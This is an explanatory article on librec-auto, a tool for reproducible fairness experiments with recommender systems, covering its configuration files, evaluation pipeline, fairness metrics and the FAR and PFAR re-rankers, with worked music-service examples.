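# librec-auto: Robin Burke's tool for reproducible experiments on fairness in recommender systems

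## What librec-auto is and why it was built

librec-auto is an open-source Python tool that automates experiments with recommender systems, the software that predicts which items a user will want and shows a ranked list of them. The experimenter writes a configuration file that names the data, the algorithm and the measures of quality. The tool then trains the algorithm, scores its recommendations and files the results. Robin Burke of the University of Colorado, Boulder, developed it with Masoud Mansoury of Eindhoven University of Technology, Nasim Sonboli of Colorado and a number of students. They made it mainly for researchers, though Sonboli, Mansoury and colleagues (2021), in *librec-auto*, report that courses at Eindhoven and Boulder have used it too.

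librec-auto is a wrapper around LibRec, another team's Java library, which supplies the recommendation algorithms. It prepares LibRec's inputs, runs it and handles its output. Burke's group added fairness metrics, which measure whether a recommender serves some groups of people worse than others, and a step that can alter recommendation lists to reduce the difference.

### Testing a recommender on old ratings

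For example, a music service might have a file of past ratings, where each row holds a listener, a track and a score. One listener, Ana, has rated ten tracks. The experimenter hides two of her ratings, does the same for everyone else, and trains the algorithm on the rest. The algorithm learns patterns across listeners, such as that people who liked what Ana liked also tended to like certain other tracks. It then recommends ten tracks to Ana, and the experimenter checks whether her two hidden tracks are among them. If one is, her precision is 1/10 (one hit in a list of ten) and her recall is 1/2 (one hit out of two hidden tracks). The algorithm's scores are the averages of precision and recall over all listeners.

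This is offline evaluation. It needs no live users, and researchers can test any number of algorithms on the same file. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) describe it as still the default in the field, but object that it rewards a system for finding what the user found anyway. If Ana would have loved a track she never came across, recommending it counts as a miss. The objection applies to any accuracy figure librec-auto produces, because the tool supports only this kind of batch test, not methods in which the recommender learns from users' reactions as it goes.

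Suppose the algorithm ranks a hundred candidate tracks for Ana, and the first one by a woman is fifteenth. If the list is cut off at ten, Ana sees no tracks by women. Re-ranking moves some tracks up the full list before it is cut to ten. It doesn't change the algorithm, so the same re-ranking step can follow any algorithm that outputs a ranked list. But it reduces accuracy, because every track that moves into the top ten pushes out one that the algorithm predicted Ana would like more. Re-rankers therefore usually have a setting for how much accuracy the experimenter is willing to give up.

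### Fairness to listeners and fairness to musicians

Listeners and musicians both have a stake in Ana's list, and a recommender can be unfair to either. The distinction librec-auto uses goes back to *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017), where people who receive recommendations are called consumers and those who supply or stand behind the items are called providers. Consumer-side fairness ("C-fairness" in the paper) means here that women and men who use the service get equally good lists. Provider-side fairness ("P-fairness") means that tracks by women and by men get a comparable chance of appearing. The protected group is the group whose treatment is in question, and it is marked as such in the data.

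Whether a recommender should be fair to consumers, providers or both depends on the application. Burke's example of a purely provider-side case is Kiva, where members make small, interest-free loans to entrepreneurs in poorer countries. The lenders are in effect donors and gain nothing directly from a recommendation, so the only fairness question is how the capital is distributed among borrowers. Rental housing requires fairness to both sides ("CP-fairness"). Minority applicants should see properties similar to those that white applicants see, and minority landlords should get well-qualified tenants at the same rate as white landlords.

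Leaving gender or race out of the data does not guarantee that a recommender is fair. Most recommenders don't use such attributes and learn only from behavior. But Burke pointed out that if men click more optimistically on high-paying jobs, a recommender that learns from clicks may show men better-paid jobs than it shows equally qualified women. This is hard to correct because some people do prefer a lower-paying job with a shorter commute, and a recommender is meant to follow such preferences.

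A further difficulty on the provider side is that providers cannot ask for recommendations and have to wait until a suitable user turns up. Balanced lists can also be unfair to them. If the music service put the same two women on everybody's list, each list would look balanced, but no other woman on the service would be recommended. Burke sketched an auction as one answer. Providers would bid for places on lists out of an artificial budget *B*, split equally between the protected group and the rest. With *p* protected providers and *q* others, each protected provider would get *B*/2*p* and each of the others *B*/2*q*, so a small protected group could bid as much in total as a large unprotected one. Burke also suggested a simpler approach, using existing techniques for diversifying lists and treating the protected items as a class to be mixed in. The re-rankers in librec-auto are closer to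 this second approach.

Burke's 2017 paper also included the platform that runs the recommender as a third stakeholder. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) adds "upstream" parties such as songwriters, who earn royalties when a singer's recording is played, "downstream" parties such as concert venues, and outside parties such as regulators. The fairness metrics in librec-auto cover only consumers and providers, though the survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that the large majority of studies looked at fairness from only one side.

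### Small settings, incompatible results

In *Fairness-aware Recommendation with librec-auto*, Sonboli, Burke and colleagues (2020) begin by arguing that, across the field, minor differences in parameters and experimental settings can yield incompatible results. This makes it hard to say definitively which algorithm is better at what.

With the music data, this can happen because two laboratories hide different ratings, differ on whether they count a three-star track as liked, cut the lists at different lengths, or leave some setting at their software's default. Readers often cannot tell which choices a laboratory made. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, examined 50 papers from the reproducibility track of RecSys, the field's main conference, and found that 29 did not report how they had split their data.

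The choice of software library also affects results. In *Improving Accountability in Recommender Systems Research Through Reproducibility*, Bellogín and Said (2021) recall their earlier comparison of libraries, which Burke's group also cites. The same algorithms on the same data gave widely different results between libraries, in precision and in how much of the catalog the recommendations covered.

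A later test, *Evaluating the performance-deviation of itemKNN in RecBole and LensKit* (2024), illustrates the size of the gap. It compared the two libraries' versions of a simple algorithm that recommends items similar to those a user already liked, using a standard dataset of 100,000 movie ratings. On nDCG, a measure of ranking accuracy that gives more credit to relevant items near the top of the list, LensKit scored 0.3067 and RecBole 0.3747. RecBole also had higher precision (0.3187 against 0.2749) but lower recall (0.2086 against 0.3206). For any one user, precision and recall count the same hits and divide them by different numbers, so averages that differ in opposite directions suggest that the libraries also differed in how they split the data or computed the scores.

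Research on fairness in recommendation had all of these problems and no settled methods. Burke, Mansoury and Sonboli (2020) wrote in *Hands-on Tutorial* that research on fairness in machine learning had developed metrics, methods and data sets for classification, which sorts cases into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse it". Recommendation had no equivalent. Toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn were built for classification, and their metrics do not always suit recommendation. A recommender may need to be fair to several parties at once. It is also meant to give different people different results, so a difference between two users' lists is not in itself a sign of harm.

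Burke's group thought a shared platform would help most, with settings in a file that other researchers can reuse, ready-made experimental procedures, and many algorithms to compare against. This deals well with settings getting lost between laboratories, but does less about differences between libraries' results. Said and Bellogín conclude that software frameworks have made experiments easier to rerun, but that differences in configuration, preprocessing and defaults can still change the results substantially.

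### What LibRec offered and what it lacked

The algorithms already existed in LibRec. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2015), who built the library, had similarly worried that the field had proposed so many algorithms that reproducing and comparing them had become a challenge. By 2021 LibRec held more than 70 algorithms, each linked to the paper it implements, and over 20 metrics. Guibing Guo's group at Northeastern University in Shenyang, China, maintained it.

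LibRec had two limits for the experiments Burke's group wanted to run, both caused by how it combined generating recommendations with evaluating them.

- **Stored results were of no further use.** Suppose an experimenter has trained an algorithm on the music data overnight and measured its precision, and in the morning wonders how often women appear on the lists. LibRec could not take the finished lists back in and apply a new metric to them. It had to compute all the recommendations again.
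- **Re-ranking was impossible.** There was no point between the algorithm and the score at which a changed list could go in. That shut out one of the most common techniques for making recommendations fairer.

librec-auto pulls the two steps apart. It keeps the recommendation lists, so that a new metric or a re-ranker can work on them later without another round of training. Burke's group also had to fill a gap in LibRec's data handling. LibRec worked from ratings and had no direct support for facts about users and items, and a metric that compares women's tracks with men's cannot run without knowing which are which.

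librec-auto is a command-line tool by design. Sonboli and colleagues found interactive notebooks convenient for exploring an algorithm, but they preferred unattended jobs for large experiments, especially on a small computing budget.

### From a two-page demo to a full account

Mansoury, Burke, Aldo Ordonez-Gauger and Xavier Sepulveda first presented librec-auto in a two-page demonstration paper, *Automating Recommender Systems Experimentation with librec-auto*, at RecSys in Vancouver in October 2018. The abstract does not mention fairness. They wanted to make it easier to study hyperparameters, the settings that an experimenter chooses before training, such as how strongly to discourage an algorithm from fitting its training data too closely. Finding out how sensitive a result is to those settings can take a very large number of runs, and existing platforms had no systematic way of doing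 them.

In April 2019, Mansoury and Burke presented the same wrapper at a workshop in Cologne in the paper *Algorithm Selection with Librec-auto* (2019). The paper's abstract is close to the one from 2018, but puts more emphasis on tuning for several metrics at once. The workshop was about how to predict which of many algorithms will do a job best, a question that Beel and Kotthoff, in *Preface* (2019), trace to the 1970s.

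librec-auto helps with that question only up to a point. Its unit of work, according to the librec-auto documentation, is the "study", a series of experiments with one algorithm and one data set. Choosing between algorithms is left to the experimenter. The developers of a rival tool, writing in *Auto-Surprise* (2020), knew of no other automated library for recommender systems at the time, but noted that its users still had to define the ranges of settings and write the script themselves. They thought a beginner might struggle with it. Their own tool selected and configured the algorithm automatically.

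librec-auto's shift to fairness became public in January 2020, when Burke, Mansoury and Sonboli gave a 180-minute tutorial in Barcelona at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They promised participants enough practice to run fairness experiments on their own data and, for the more technical, a basis for writing new algorithms and metrics. In September, with Zijun Liu as a fourth author, they gave a second RecSys demonstration, this time online. It introduced the fairness metrics, the re-ranking step and better support for data about users and items. librec-auto also moved to LibRec 3.0, which added deep learning algorithms.

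The ten-page paper for the information-retrieval conference CIKM in November 2021 was, by its authors' account, the first full discussion of the tool. It documents release 0.2 and adds an automatic search for good hyperparameter values. Ziyue Guo, Shreyas Kadekodi, Weiwen Liu and Andrew Schwartz joined Sonboli, Mansoury, Zijun Liu and Burke as authors.

The three publications on fairness all acknowledge US National Science Foundation grant 1911025. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists it at $513,900 to the University of Colorado, from October 2019 to September 2022. The grant was for research on fair recommendation in philanthropy, employment and news, and librec-auto was only part of that work. According to the award text, the lack of established data sets and metrics was an obstacle for researchers, and the project would add its software to open-source platforms for others to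 use.

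## How a study is configured, run and repeated

To run librec-auto on the music data, an experimenter makes a study folder with a subfolder called `conf` and puts a `config.xml` file in the subfolder. One command then runs everything the file specifies. A study covers one algorithm and one data set. If the file lists several values for a hyperparameter, librec-auto runs one experiment for every combination of values and gives each its own numbered folder.

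### From the configuration file to the results

The configuration file has a section for each stage of the work. Sonboli and colleagues chose XML because both people and the software have to work with the file. They found LibRec's own settings format, a flat list of keys and values, hard to manage and to adapt for a new study. They also considered JSON but thought XML was more self-explanatory, and they wanted the file to double as documentation of the experiments.

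Settings that many studies share can go into a separate library file. In an example from the *How-Tos* page of librec-auto's manual, the library holds a nearest-neighbor algorithm named `itemknn50`. A study can import it by name, change one setting and keep the rest. This avoids copying the same lines into every study, where a mistake could make two studies differ.

For each experiment, librec-auto writes a smaller configuration file from the study's main one and translates the parts that LibRec needs into LibRec's format. It saves both files in the experiment's folder. According to librec-auto's *Run a Study*, experimenters should edit only the main file, not these copies.

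The next step splits the ratings into training and test data. In *k*-fold cross-validation, the tool divides the ratings into *k* parts, called folds, and trains the algorithm *k* times, each time hiding a different fold for testing. Experimenters can instead hide one rating per user, train on the oldest ratings and test on the newest, or supply their own training and test files. librec-auto can save the split in the data folder for later studies to reuse, which LibRec alone does not do.

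LibRec then trains the algorithm and produces either predicted ratings or ranked lists, depending on the metrics. A single study can't mix rating metrics with ranking metrics. An experimenter who wants ranked lists has to request them explicitly. A newer edition of librec-auto's *Run a Study* includes this among its "gotchas", because forgetting it leads to "very strange ranking results". librec-auto saves the output in the `result` folder, with one file per fold, and LibRec's messages in the `log` folder.

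If the study includes re-ranking, a Python script reads the saved lists, copies them to a folder called `original` and puts the reordered ones in `result`, where the evaluation step reads them. Re-ranking has its own command, and evaluation can run alone on saved lists, using LibRec's metrics or ones the experimenter writes in Python.

Post-processing is the optional last step. *Produce CSV Output* (Burke and Liu, 2020) describes a script that writes two files, one with every metric for every fold and one with the averages over the folds. Other scripts draw charts or post results to Slack and Dropbox, which is useful when a job runs overnight. Those services need access keys, which another script encrypts so that researchers can share the configuration file safely.

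### Counting the runs in the sample file

The 2021 paper includes a short sample file. Its main settings are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 202001 |
| Split | 3 folds, 80% of each user's ratings for training |
| Algorithm | biased matrix factorization, 20 factors, at most 25 iterations |
| Item regularization | 0.01 and 0.05 |
| Metrics | precision and nDCG on lists of ten |
| Post-processing | both CSV files |

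Biased matrix factorization predicts Ana's rating of a track as

*m* + *a* + *t* + *p* · *q*

Here *m* is the average of all ratings, *a* is how far Ana's ratings tend to lie above or below that average, and *t* is the same for the track. The last term measures how well Ana and the track match. The algorithm learns a list of 20 numbers for Ana (*p*) and another for the track (*q*), multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the products. Item regularization is a penalty that keeps the numbers in *q* small, so a track with only three ratings does not get an extreme profile.

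Two values of item regularization make two experiments. In each experiment, librec-auto trains the algorithm once for each of the three folds, so the study takes six training runs. The detailed CSV file has six values for each metric, and the summary file has two.

Suppose the experimenter adds a re-ranker. The paper's example tries two values, 0.3 and 0.0, for a setting called lambda. Ziyue Guo (2021) explains in *Rerank* that higher values favor diversity and lower values favor accuracy, so 0.0 can serve as the baseline. Two algorithm settings and two lambda values now make four experiments. Training separately for each would take 12 runs, but librec-auto detects when only the re-ranker's setting differs and computes the algorithm's results once for each algorithm setting. The study still takes six training runs, and the script re-ranks each of the six sets of lists once with each lambda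 value.

The experimenter also has to increase the list length. According to librec-auto's *Configuration File*, the list size in the metrics section controls how many items the algorithm outputs. If it stays at ten, the re-ranker can reorder Ana's ten tracks but can't bring in the fifteenth, which was the first by a woman. The experimenter should set it to 100, for example, and have the re-ranker cut the lists to ten. The study's configuration file then shows a list size of 100 for a score that librec-auto computed on lists of ten, which could easily mislead someone reading it later. The developers expected to change this in a future release.

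### Two ways to search for hyperparameters

The sample file uses grid search, which tries every combination of the listed values. This is certain to find the best combination on the list, but the experimenter has to list sensible values, and the number of experiments grows quickly. Four hyperparameters with five values each make 625 experiments, or 1,875 training runs with three folds. librec-auto can run experiments in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computing.

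The alternative is black-box optimization. The experimenter gives a lower and an upper bound for each hyperparameter, a metric to optimize and a number of tries, and the Python package optuna picks the values. Sonboli and colleagues report that optuna's Tree of Parzen Estimators (TPE) method did better than the other options they considered, though they give no figures. TPE separates the values it has tried into those that scored well and the rest, and estimates how each group is spread over the range. It then favors values that are common in the first group and rare in the second. For example, if item regularization near 0.02 has worked well so far, more of the next tries will be near 0.02. The method is still current, and *New LensKit-Auto brings TPE, DeepCAVE and new LensKit Core features* (2026) announced its addition to another tool for automating recommender experiments.

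In the paper's example, the optimizer gets 25 tries between 0.01 and 0.05. With three folds, that would be 75 training runs, compared with six for the grid, so TPE doesn't reduce the number of runs when there is one hyperparameter and two values to compare. It helps when there are many hyperparameters, because the experimenter sets the number of tries, which doesn't multiply with each added hyperparameter. But it may miss the best combination. According to the librec-auto manual, the first 20 tries are random by default, which would leave only five of the 25 for the optimizer to choose. Black-box optimization works only for numbers, not for choices such as which similarity measure to use.

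In the release that the 2021 paper describes, experimenters could combine re-ranking with grid search but not with black-box optimization. This was the main drawback of black-box optimization for fairness research. Experimenters could tune the algorithm with TPE first, then fix its settings and run a grid search over the re-ranker's settings in a second study. However, the regularization that gives a user the best list before re-ranking won't necessarily give them the best one afterwards.

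Both kinds of search can also make results look better than they are. The pipeline in the paper has training and test data, but no validation set for choosing hyperparameters. If an experimenter reports the best of 625 test scores, that score is probably partly due to luck. To avoid this, the experimenter would need to set some ratings aside before the search starts.

### Are the data and the configuration enough?

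Sonboli and colleagues claim that researchers only need to distribute their data and their `conf` folder, because running librec-auto reproduces everything else. This is roughly right for a study that uses only built-in parts, as long as whoever repeats it installs the same version of the software.

The random seed fixes the random choices that librec-auto makes, such as which ratings go into which fold. But the seed is optional, and it gives the same folds only if the code draws its random numbers in the same way. Saved splits are safer, because a second laboratory can read them from a file. The sample study saves its splits in the data folder, which is outside the study folder, so a researcher who shares only the original ratings file and the `conf` folder leaves out the splits.

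A bigger problem is that the sample file doesn't record the version of librec-auto. The file imports the package's library of default settings, which supplies any biased matrix factorization setting the file leaves out. If a later release changed a default, the same file would give different results.

The stable manual also differs from the 2021 paper on the package used for black-box optimization, listing scikit-optimize where the paper has optuna. According to the release notes from Sonboli and colleagues, version 0.2.6 added TPE through optuna. Both documents give the same lines for the configuration file, so the same file could start a different search depending on the version. That search could try different values and select different ones as best, without any error message.

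In *Use Fairness Metrics* (April 2021), Sonboli and Burke told experimenters to name the protected feature (the column that marks the protected group) in the metrics section of the configuration file, and allowed only one per study. By October, they had moved this setting to a section for features, where experimenters could declare several. They noted that this differed from earlier versions, so an older fairness study may need editing before it will run. They also warned that error checking for configuration files was weak and that a mismatch could make the system break unpredictably.

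Researchers can deal with most of this by stating which version of librec-auto they used. The Python Package Index, a public store of Python software, has separate pages for Sonboli and colleagues' releases 0.2.9 and 0.2.13, each with a checksum that lets others confirm they have the same file. The package includes a compiled copy of LibRec, so the librec-auto version also determines the LibRec version.

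It does not keep the rest of the computer's software constant. librec-auto needs Java 8, Python and other Python packages, according to its *Quickstart guide*. Docker, which bundles software with the environment it runs in, could help. The setup file in librec-auto's *Development* only installs the tool and runs no experiments, but a researcher could extend it and share the bundle.

Data preparation happens before librec-auto starts, so the configuration file doesn't record it. On the music service, someone may have dropped listeners with few ratings, or decided how to label a band with two women and two men. If the researcher shares the finished files, others can rerun the study but can't see why the data includes some listeners and not others. If the license forbids sharing the data, they have to repeat the preparation from a description.

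A study can use the experimenter's own Python scripts for the algorithm, the metrics, the re-ranking or the post-processing. The configuration file only points to these scripts, so the researcher has to share them too, along with any library files outside the `conf` folder. If a script makes its own random choices, its author should also make sure it uses a fixed seed. librec-auto's `--dry_run` option prints the exact command for each script, so a second laboratory can compare its commands with the original ones.

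### When the text and the file disagree

The text of the 2021 paper describes the sample configuration file as five-fold cross-validation, but the file sets three folds. The manual has a very similar example with five, so the developers probably changed the file and forgot to update the text. Someone who followed the text would do ten training runs instead of six and would probably get somewhat different averages. This is a good argument for sharing configuration files, since a paper can describe an experiment wrongly.

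But the file can also be misleading. It specifies that 80% of each user's ratings be used for training. According to the newer edition of the librec-auto manual, LibRec has ignored such settings in cross-validation since version 3.0. It instead divides all the ratings at random into equal folds, which still leaves 80% for training with five folds but only two-thirds with three.

The folds are also no longer balanced for each user. Ana's ten ratings might be divided five, three and two. They could even all land in one fold, though this is unlikely, and the algorithm would then have no ratings from her to train on when librec-auto tested it on that fold. A laboratory that reran the file with the same version would get the original folds, but one that rebuilt the experiment in other software by following the file literally would get different ones.

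### Repeating a result and confirming it

An exact rerun shows that the same software produces the same numbers from the same data, but not that the finding is true. Suppose that, with seed 202001, the lists recommended to women on the music service have a precision 0.02 lower than the lists recommended to men. Rerunning the study with that seed will produce the same gap, even if an unlucky split or a bug in LibRec caused it.

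Researchers can test whether the gap is real by changing the seed or the number of folds, and librec-auto lets them change either by editing one line. They can also use the saved splits to train another library's version of the algorithm on the same ratings. If the gap then disappears, the split isn't the cause, and they can look at how the two libraries implement the algorithm or compute the scores. Testing the finding on a second music service takes more work, because someone has to prepare the new data and decide again who belongs to the protected group.

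## How the tool measures fairness and re-ranks lists

librec-auto reads which tracks or listeners are protected from a feature file, where each line has the ID of a track or listener, the name of a feature and a value. A value of 1 means protected. Experimenters can leave out lines with a value of 0, which keeps the file short but means that a track by an artist of unknown gender counts as unprotected, like a track by a man. Such gaps are a practical problem. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) used book data from GoodReads with female authors as the protected group, and group membership was unknown for some of the books.

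Sonboli and colleagues sort their metrics by side and by whether they concern groups or individuals. Group fairness, in their account, rests on the assumption that the data reflect society's biases, so a recommender should serve the groups equally well despite the differences in the data. Individual fairness rests on the assumption that the data are free of such bias, so a recommender should treat similar individuals similarly. Most of the tool's metrics follow the first assumption. The table lists the main ones, with the sides given in the October 2021 manual.

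| Metric | Side | Type | Fairest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | both | group | 0 |
| *p*-percent rule | provider | group | 1 |
| Discounted proportional fairness | both | group | the highest (least negative) |
| Value unfairness and related error metrics | consumer | group | 0 |
| Miscalibration | consumer | individual | 0 |
| Gini index | provider | individual | 0 |

### Metrics for musicians

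Provider statistical parity compares the two groups' shares of the places on recommendation lists. Sonboli and Burke define the score as the unprotected share minus the protected share. If women are the protected group and have 30% of the places, and men have 70%, the score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. But Sonboli and Burke also write that the score runs from +1, when the lists contain only protected items, to −1, when they contain only unprotected ones, which would make it −0.4. A reader who finds a score of 0.4 in a paper can't tell from the manual which group had the larger share. Experimenters can find out which sign the tool uses by running the metric on lists that contain only tracks by women.

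The score also takes no account of how many tracks each group has in the catalog. The *p*-percent rule does. It requires that

min(*a*/*b*, *b*/*a*) ≥ *p*/100

where *a* is the proportion of protected items that the system recommends and *b* is the same proportion for the others. If it recommends 12 of 40 tracks by women and 30 of 60 by men, the proportions are 0.30 and 0.50, and the ratio is 0.6. That is below 0.8, the usual threshold, which comes from a rule of thumb in US employment law.

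The two metrics can give different results. If the system recommended 16 of the 40 tracks by women and 24 of the 60 by men, both proportions would be 0.4 and their ratio would be 1, the ideal value. But if each of these tracks appeared once, tracks by women would fill 40% of the places and tracks by men 60%, so statistical parity would show a gap of 0.2. An experimenter has to decide whether a fair share means half the places or a share in line with the catalog.

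Both metrics count appearances, and a musician gains little from appearing on the list of someone who dislikes the music. Discounted proportional fairness counts hits instead. It adds up the ranking utility (based on nDCG) that each group receives, converts it to a share of the total, and sums the logarithms of the shares:

*f* = Σ log(group's utility / total utility)

With natural logarithms, shares of 0.2 and 0.8 give a score of −1.61 − 0.22 = −1.83. Equal shares give about −1.39, the highest possible score for two groups. The score is −1.83 whichever group has the smaller share, so it needs to be reported with the shares. If one group gets no hits, its share is 0 and the logarithm is undefined. The manual gives no rule for this case.

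The Gini index measures how unevenly the system spreads recommendations over the catalog, without dividing anyone into groups. It is 0 if every item appears equally often and rises as recommendations concentrate on fewer items. It is less clear what the index is calculated over in librec-auto, because the descriptions differ. Sonboli and colleagues described it in 2020 as calculated over the exposure of groups, but their 2021paper refers to providers and the manual refers to items. The choice can change the result. For example, if one musician recorded half the tracks on a service, showing every track equally often would still spread exposure very unevenly among musicians.

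### Metrics for listeners

Consumer statistical parity is the average precision of the protected group's lists minus that of the other group's. If women's lists average 0.10 and men's 0.12, the score is −0.02. The provider metric is defined with the subtraction in the opposite order. In September 2020, librec-auto's *Supported Algorithms* described the consumer metric as parity of nDCG, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

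A faulty feature file can also produce a misleading score, because the metric returns one group's average precision when the other group is empty. If an experimenter forgot to mark any women, all listeners would count as unprotected, and the score would be their average precision. With equal numbers of women and men, that would be 0.11, which looks like a large gap in favor of women.

Value unfairness works with predicted ratings. For each track, it takes the average error in the predictions for women (*w*) and for men (*m*), and then averages the differences over all *n* tracks:

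*U* = (1/*n*) Σ |*w* − *m*|

Suppose women and men both give the first track an average of 4.0 stars, but the algorithm predicts 3.5 for women and 4.5 for men. The errors are −0.5 and +0.5, a difference of 1.0. For the second track, the predictions are 0.2 too high for both groups, so the difference is 0. Value unfairness is the average of the two differences, 0.5.

The formula removes the sign of each track's difference before averaging, so tracks with opposite errors add to the score instead of canceling out. A high value therefore does not show that the algorithm consistently overestimates one group's ratings and underestimates the other's, although Sonboli and Burke write that it does.

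A related metric, absolute unfairness, ignores the direction of the errors and gives the first track a 0, because the predictions are equally far off for both groups. Underestimation unfairness counts only predictions that are too low, and Sonboli and Burke recommend it where a missed recommendation does the most harm. They recommend overestimation unfairness, which counts only predictions that are too high, where users spend a lot of time checking each suggestion. Non-parity unfairness compares only the groups' average predicted ratings, so it can show a gap even if every prediction is correct.

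librec-auto can't combine rating and ranking metrics in one study, so a researcher who wants to measure both value unfairness and provider statistical parity for one algorithm needs two studies.

Miscalibration concerns individual listeners. If 70% of what Ana plays is jazz and 30% is folk, a list of ten jazz tracks is miscalibrated, even if she would enjoy them all. The metric uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and is very sensitive to small discrepancies.

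### What the scores can and cannot show

A fairness score is hard to interpret without knowing which scores are possible. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, Rampisela (2025) examined a wide range of fairness measures and found that many, including the Gini index, can't reach the ends of their supposed range. Suppose the music service has 50,000 tracks and recommends ten to each of 1,000 listeners. There are only 10,000 places, so at least 40,000 tracks get none, and the Gini index can't fall below 0.8. A score of 0.82 would look very unfair but be close to the best possible. Rampisela corrects this by rescaling the measure so that 0 and 1 correspond to the fairest and least fair recommendations actually possible.

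Rampisela also found in the thesis that measures with the same range can give very different impressions of the same systems. In one example from earlier research, two measures both ran from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair), but one scored the systems between 0 and 0.04 and the other scored them between 0.6 and 1. Rampisela concludes that some measures are better for comparing models than for judging a single one. This suits librec-auto, which researchers use mainly for comparisons, but they can learn little about whether a system is fair from a score of 0.04 alone.

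Group scores can also hide large differences between individuals. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) showed, in experiments with eight runs on three data sets, that recommendations can be highly fair to groups but very unfair to individuals. The thesis illustrates this with two hand-picked groups of 11 and 901 users, whose average nDCG scores were 0.546 and 0.471. The Gini index of nDCG was 0.037 between the groups but 0.446 across all the individual users. The groups had similar averages because each contained both well-served and badly served people.

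librec-auto's consumer metrics would miss this. The group metrics compare averages, and miscalibration measures how well a list matches a user's tastes, not how much accuracy varies between users. An experimenter could calculate the variation from the saved lists with a Python script. On the provider side the evidence is thinner, because Rampisela left out measures for groups of items, such as the *p*-percent rule.

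### Re-ranking with FAR and PFAR

Two of the re-rankers come from Burke's own research. Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, introduced FAR (Fairness-Aware Re-ranking) and a personalized version, PFAR. Both build the new list one item at a time. At each step, they score every remaining candidate *v* for user *u* and add the one with the highest score:

score = *P*(*v*|*u*) + λ · τ · Σ *P*(*d*|*u*) · [*v* is from *d*] · [nothing on the list is from *d*]

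The first term is the algorithm's estimate of how much the user will like the item. The sum runs over the providers *d*, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. An item therefore gets a bonus only if its provider is not yet on the list. *P*(*d*|*u*) is the weight of each provider, which is the same for all by default. Lambda (λ) sets the strength of the bonus, and tau (τ) is the user's tolerance for variety, which FAR fixes at 1.

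Suppose Ana has three candidate tracks, and women and men count as the two providers, each with a weight of 0.5. Tracks A and B are by men and have estimates of 0.90 and 0.80, while Track C is by a woman and has an estimate of 0.65. If λ is 0.6, the bonus in FAR is 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.30.

1. The list is empty, so all three tracks get the bonus. A wins with 1.20.
2. Men are now on the list, so B gets no bonus and stays at 0.80. C has 0.65 + 0.30 = 0.95 and wins.
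3. Only B is left.

The order is A, C, B. If the list has room for two, C has replaced B.

PFAR calculates τ as the entropy of the distribution of a user's past ratings over providers. If Ana has divided her ratings evenly between women and men, τ is 0.69 (with natural logarithms), the bonus is 0.21, and C still takes second place with 0.86. Another listener, Ben, has given 90% of his ratings to men, so his τ is 0.33 and his bonus about 0.10. C then scores only 0.75, and B stays second. A listener who has rated only men has a τ of 0, so PFAR respects that taste and leaves the list unchanged, even if it includes no women.

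With only two groups, the formula also stops giving a bonus to tracks by women once one is on the list, so a list of ten may end up with a single woman on it. Liu and Burke designed the method to cover many providers and treated a protected group as a special case. librec-auto's script has a `binary` setting, but Guo says only that it shows "if the data is binary type", so an experimenter would have to read the code to find out whether it changes this behavior.

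### The 2018 test

Liu and Burke tested both versions on two sets of film ratings, FilmTrust (1,508 users) and MovieLens 1M (6,040 users). They used four algorithms from LibRec 2.0 to generate lists of 100 candidates, then re-ranked each list and kept the top ten. They measured fairness as the average share of providers that appeared on a user's list. With λ set so that nDCG fell by 5%, this share rose by at least 40% in relative terms in every case. In the weakest case, it rose from 43% to 61%.

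The test shows that the method does what its formula rewards, with a modest loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence about fairness because the data had no information about providers, so Liu and Burke invented ten and assigned the films to them at random. A user's apparent tolerance for different providers therefore resulted mostly from chance, and comparing PFAR with FAR on these data reveals little about personalization.

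They also ran a more realistic test on loans from Kiva, with eight world regions as the providers. Before re-ranking, Oceania had 2% of the loan categories but 0.2% of the recommendations. With the same 5% loss of nDCG, average coverage rose from 34% of the regions to about 69% with one version and 70% with the other.

Reusing a configuration file's λ with another algorithm can make the re-ranker far stronger or weaker than it was in the original study, because the bonus is weighed against the algorithm's own scores, and algorithms score on different scales. In the results, the λ that reduced nDCG by 5% ranged from 0.06 to 8.79, depending on the algorithm, the data and the version of the re-ranker.

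### The other re-rankers

Guo's manual page from February 2021 lists scripts for FAR, PFAR, FA\*IR and MMR. The paper from November has seven re-rankers.

- **OFAiR** extends PFAR to several protected groups and lets the experimenter control how strongly it promotes each.
- **FA\*IR** puts protected and unprotected items in separate queues and draws from both. It uses a statistical test to check whether the list has too few protected items so far. Its main setting, alpha, is the accepted risk of a false alarm, so a lower alpha makes it less strict.
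- **MMR** (maximal marginal relevance) adds items that are both relevant and unlike those already on the list. It needs no protected group.
- **xQuAD**, which FAR builds on, diversifies a list over named aspects, such as genres.
- **Calibrated recommendations** bring each list closer to the user's past mix of interests. For Ana, that would mean about three folk tracks in ten.

All seven re-rankers work on one list at a time, so they don't solve the problem Burke raised in 2017, in which the same two women appear on everybody's list. When a re-ranker processes Ana's list, it has no information about which tracks are already on everyone else's. Sonboli and colleagues planned to add batch re-rankers, which optimize all the lists together.

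### One protected group at a time

The 2021 paper lists three restrictions on fairness studies. Protected groups had to be binary, a study could cover only one side, such as musicians or listeners, and everything in it had to use the same definition of "protected". Sonboli and colleagues give male, female and non-binary musicians as an example of groups to compare, but the metrics could only compare one of these groups with the other two combined. Multistakeholder fairness involves questions such as whether re-ranking lists in favor of women musicians gives women listeners worse recommendations, but a researcher couldn't do that re-ranking and check its effect on listeners in the same study.

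The version described in the October 2021 manual removes some of these limits. Experimenters can use different protected features for the algorithm, the metrics and the re-ranker. For metrics written in Python, they can also specify which values count as protected. In the manual's example, values 1 to 4 of a national income feature are protected, so the experimenter doesn't need a new file with only zeros and ones.

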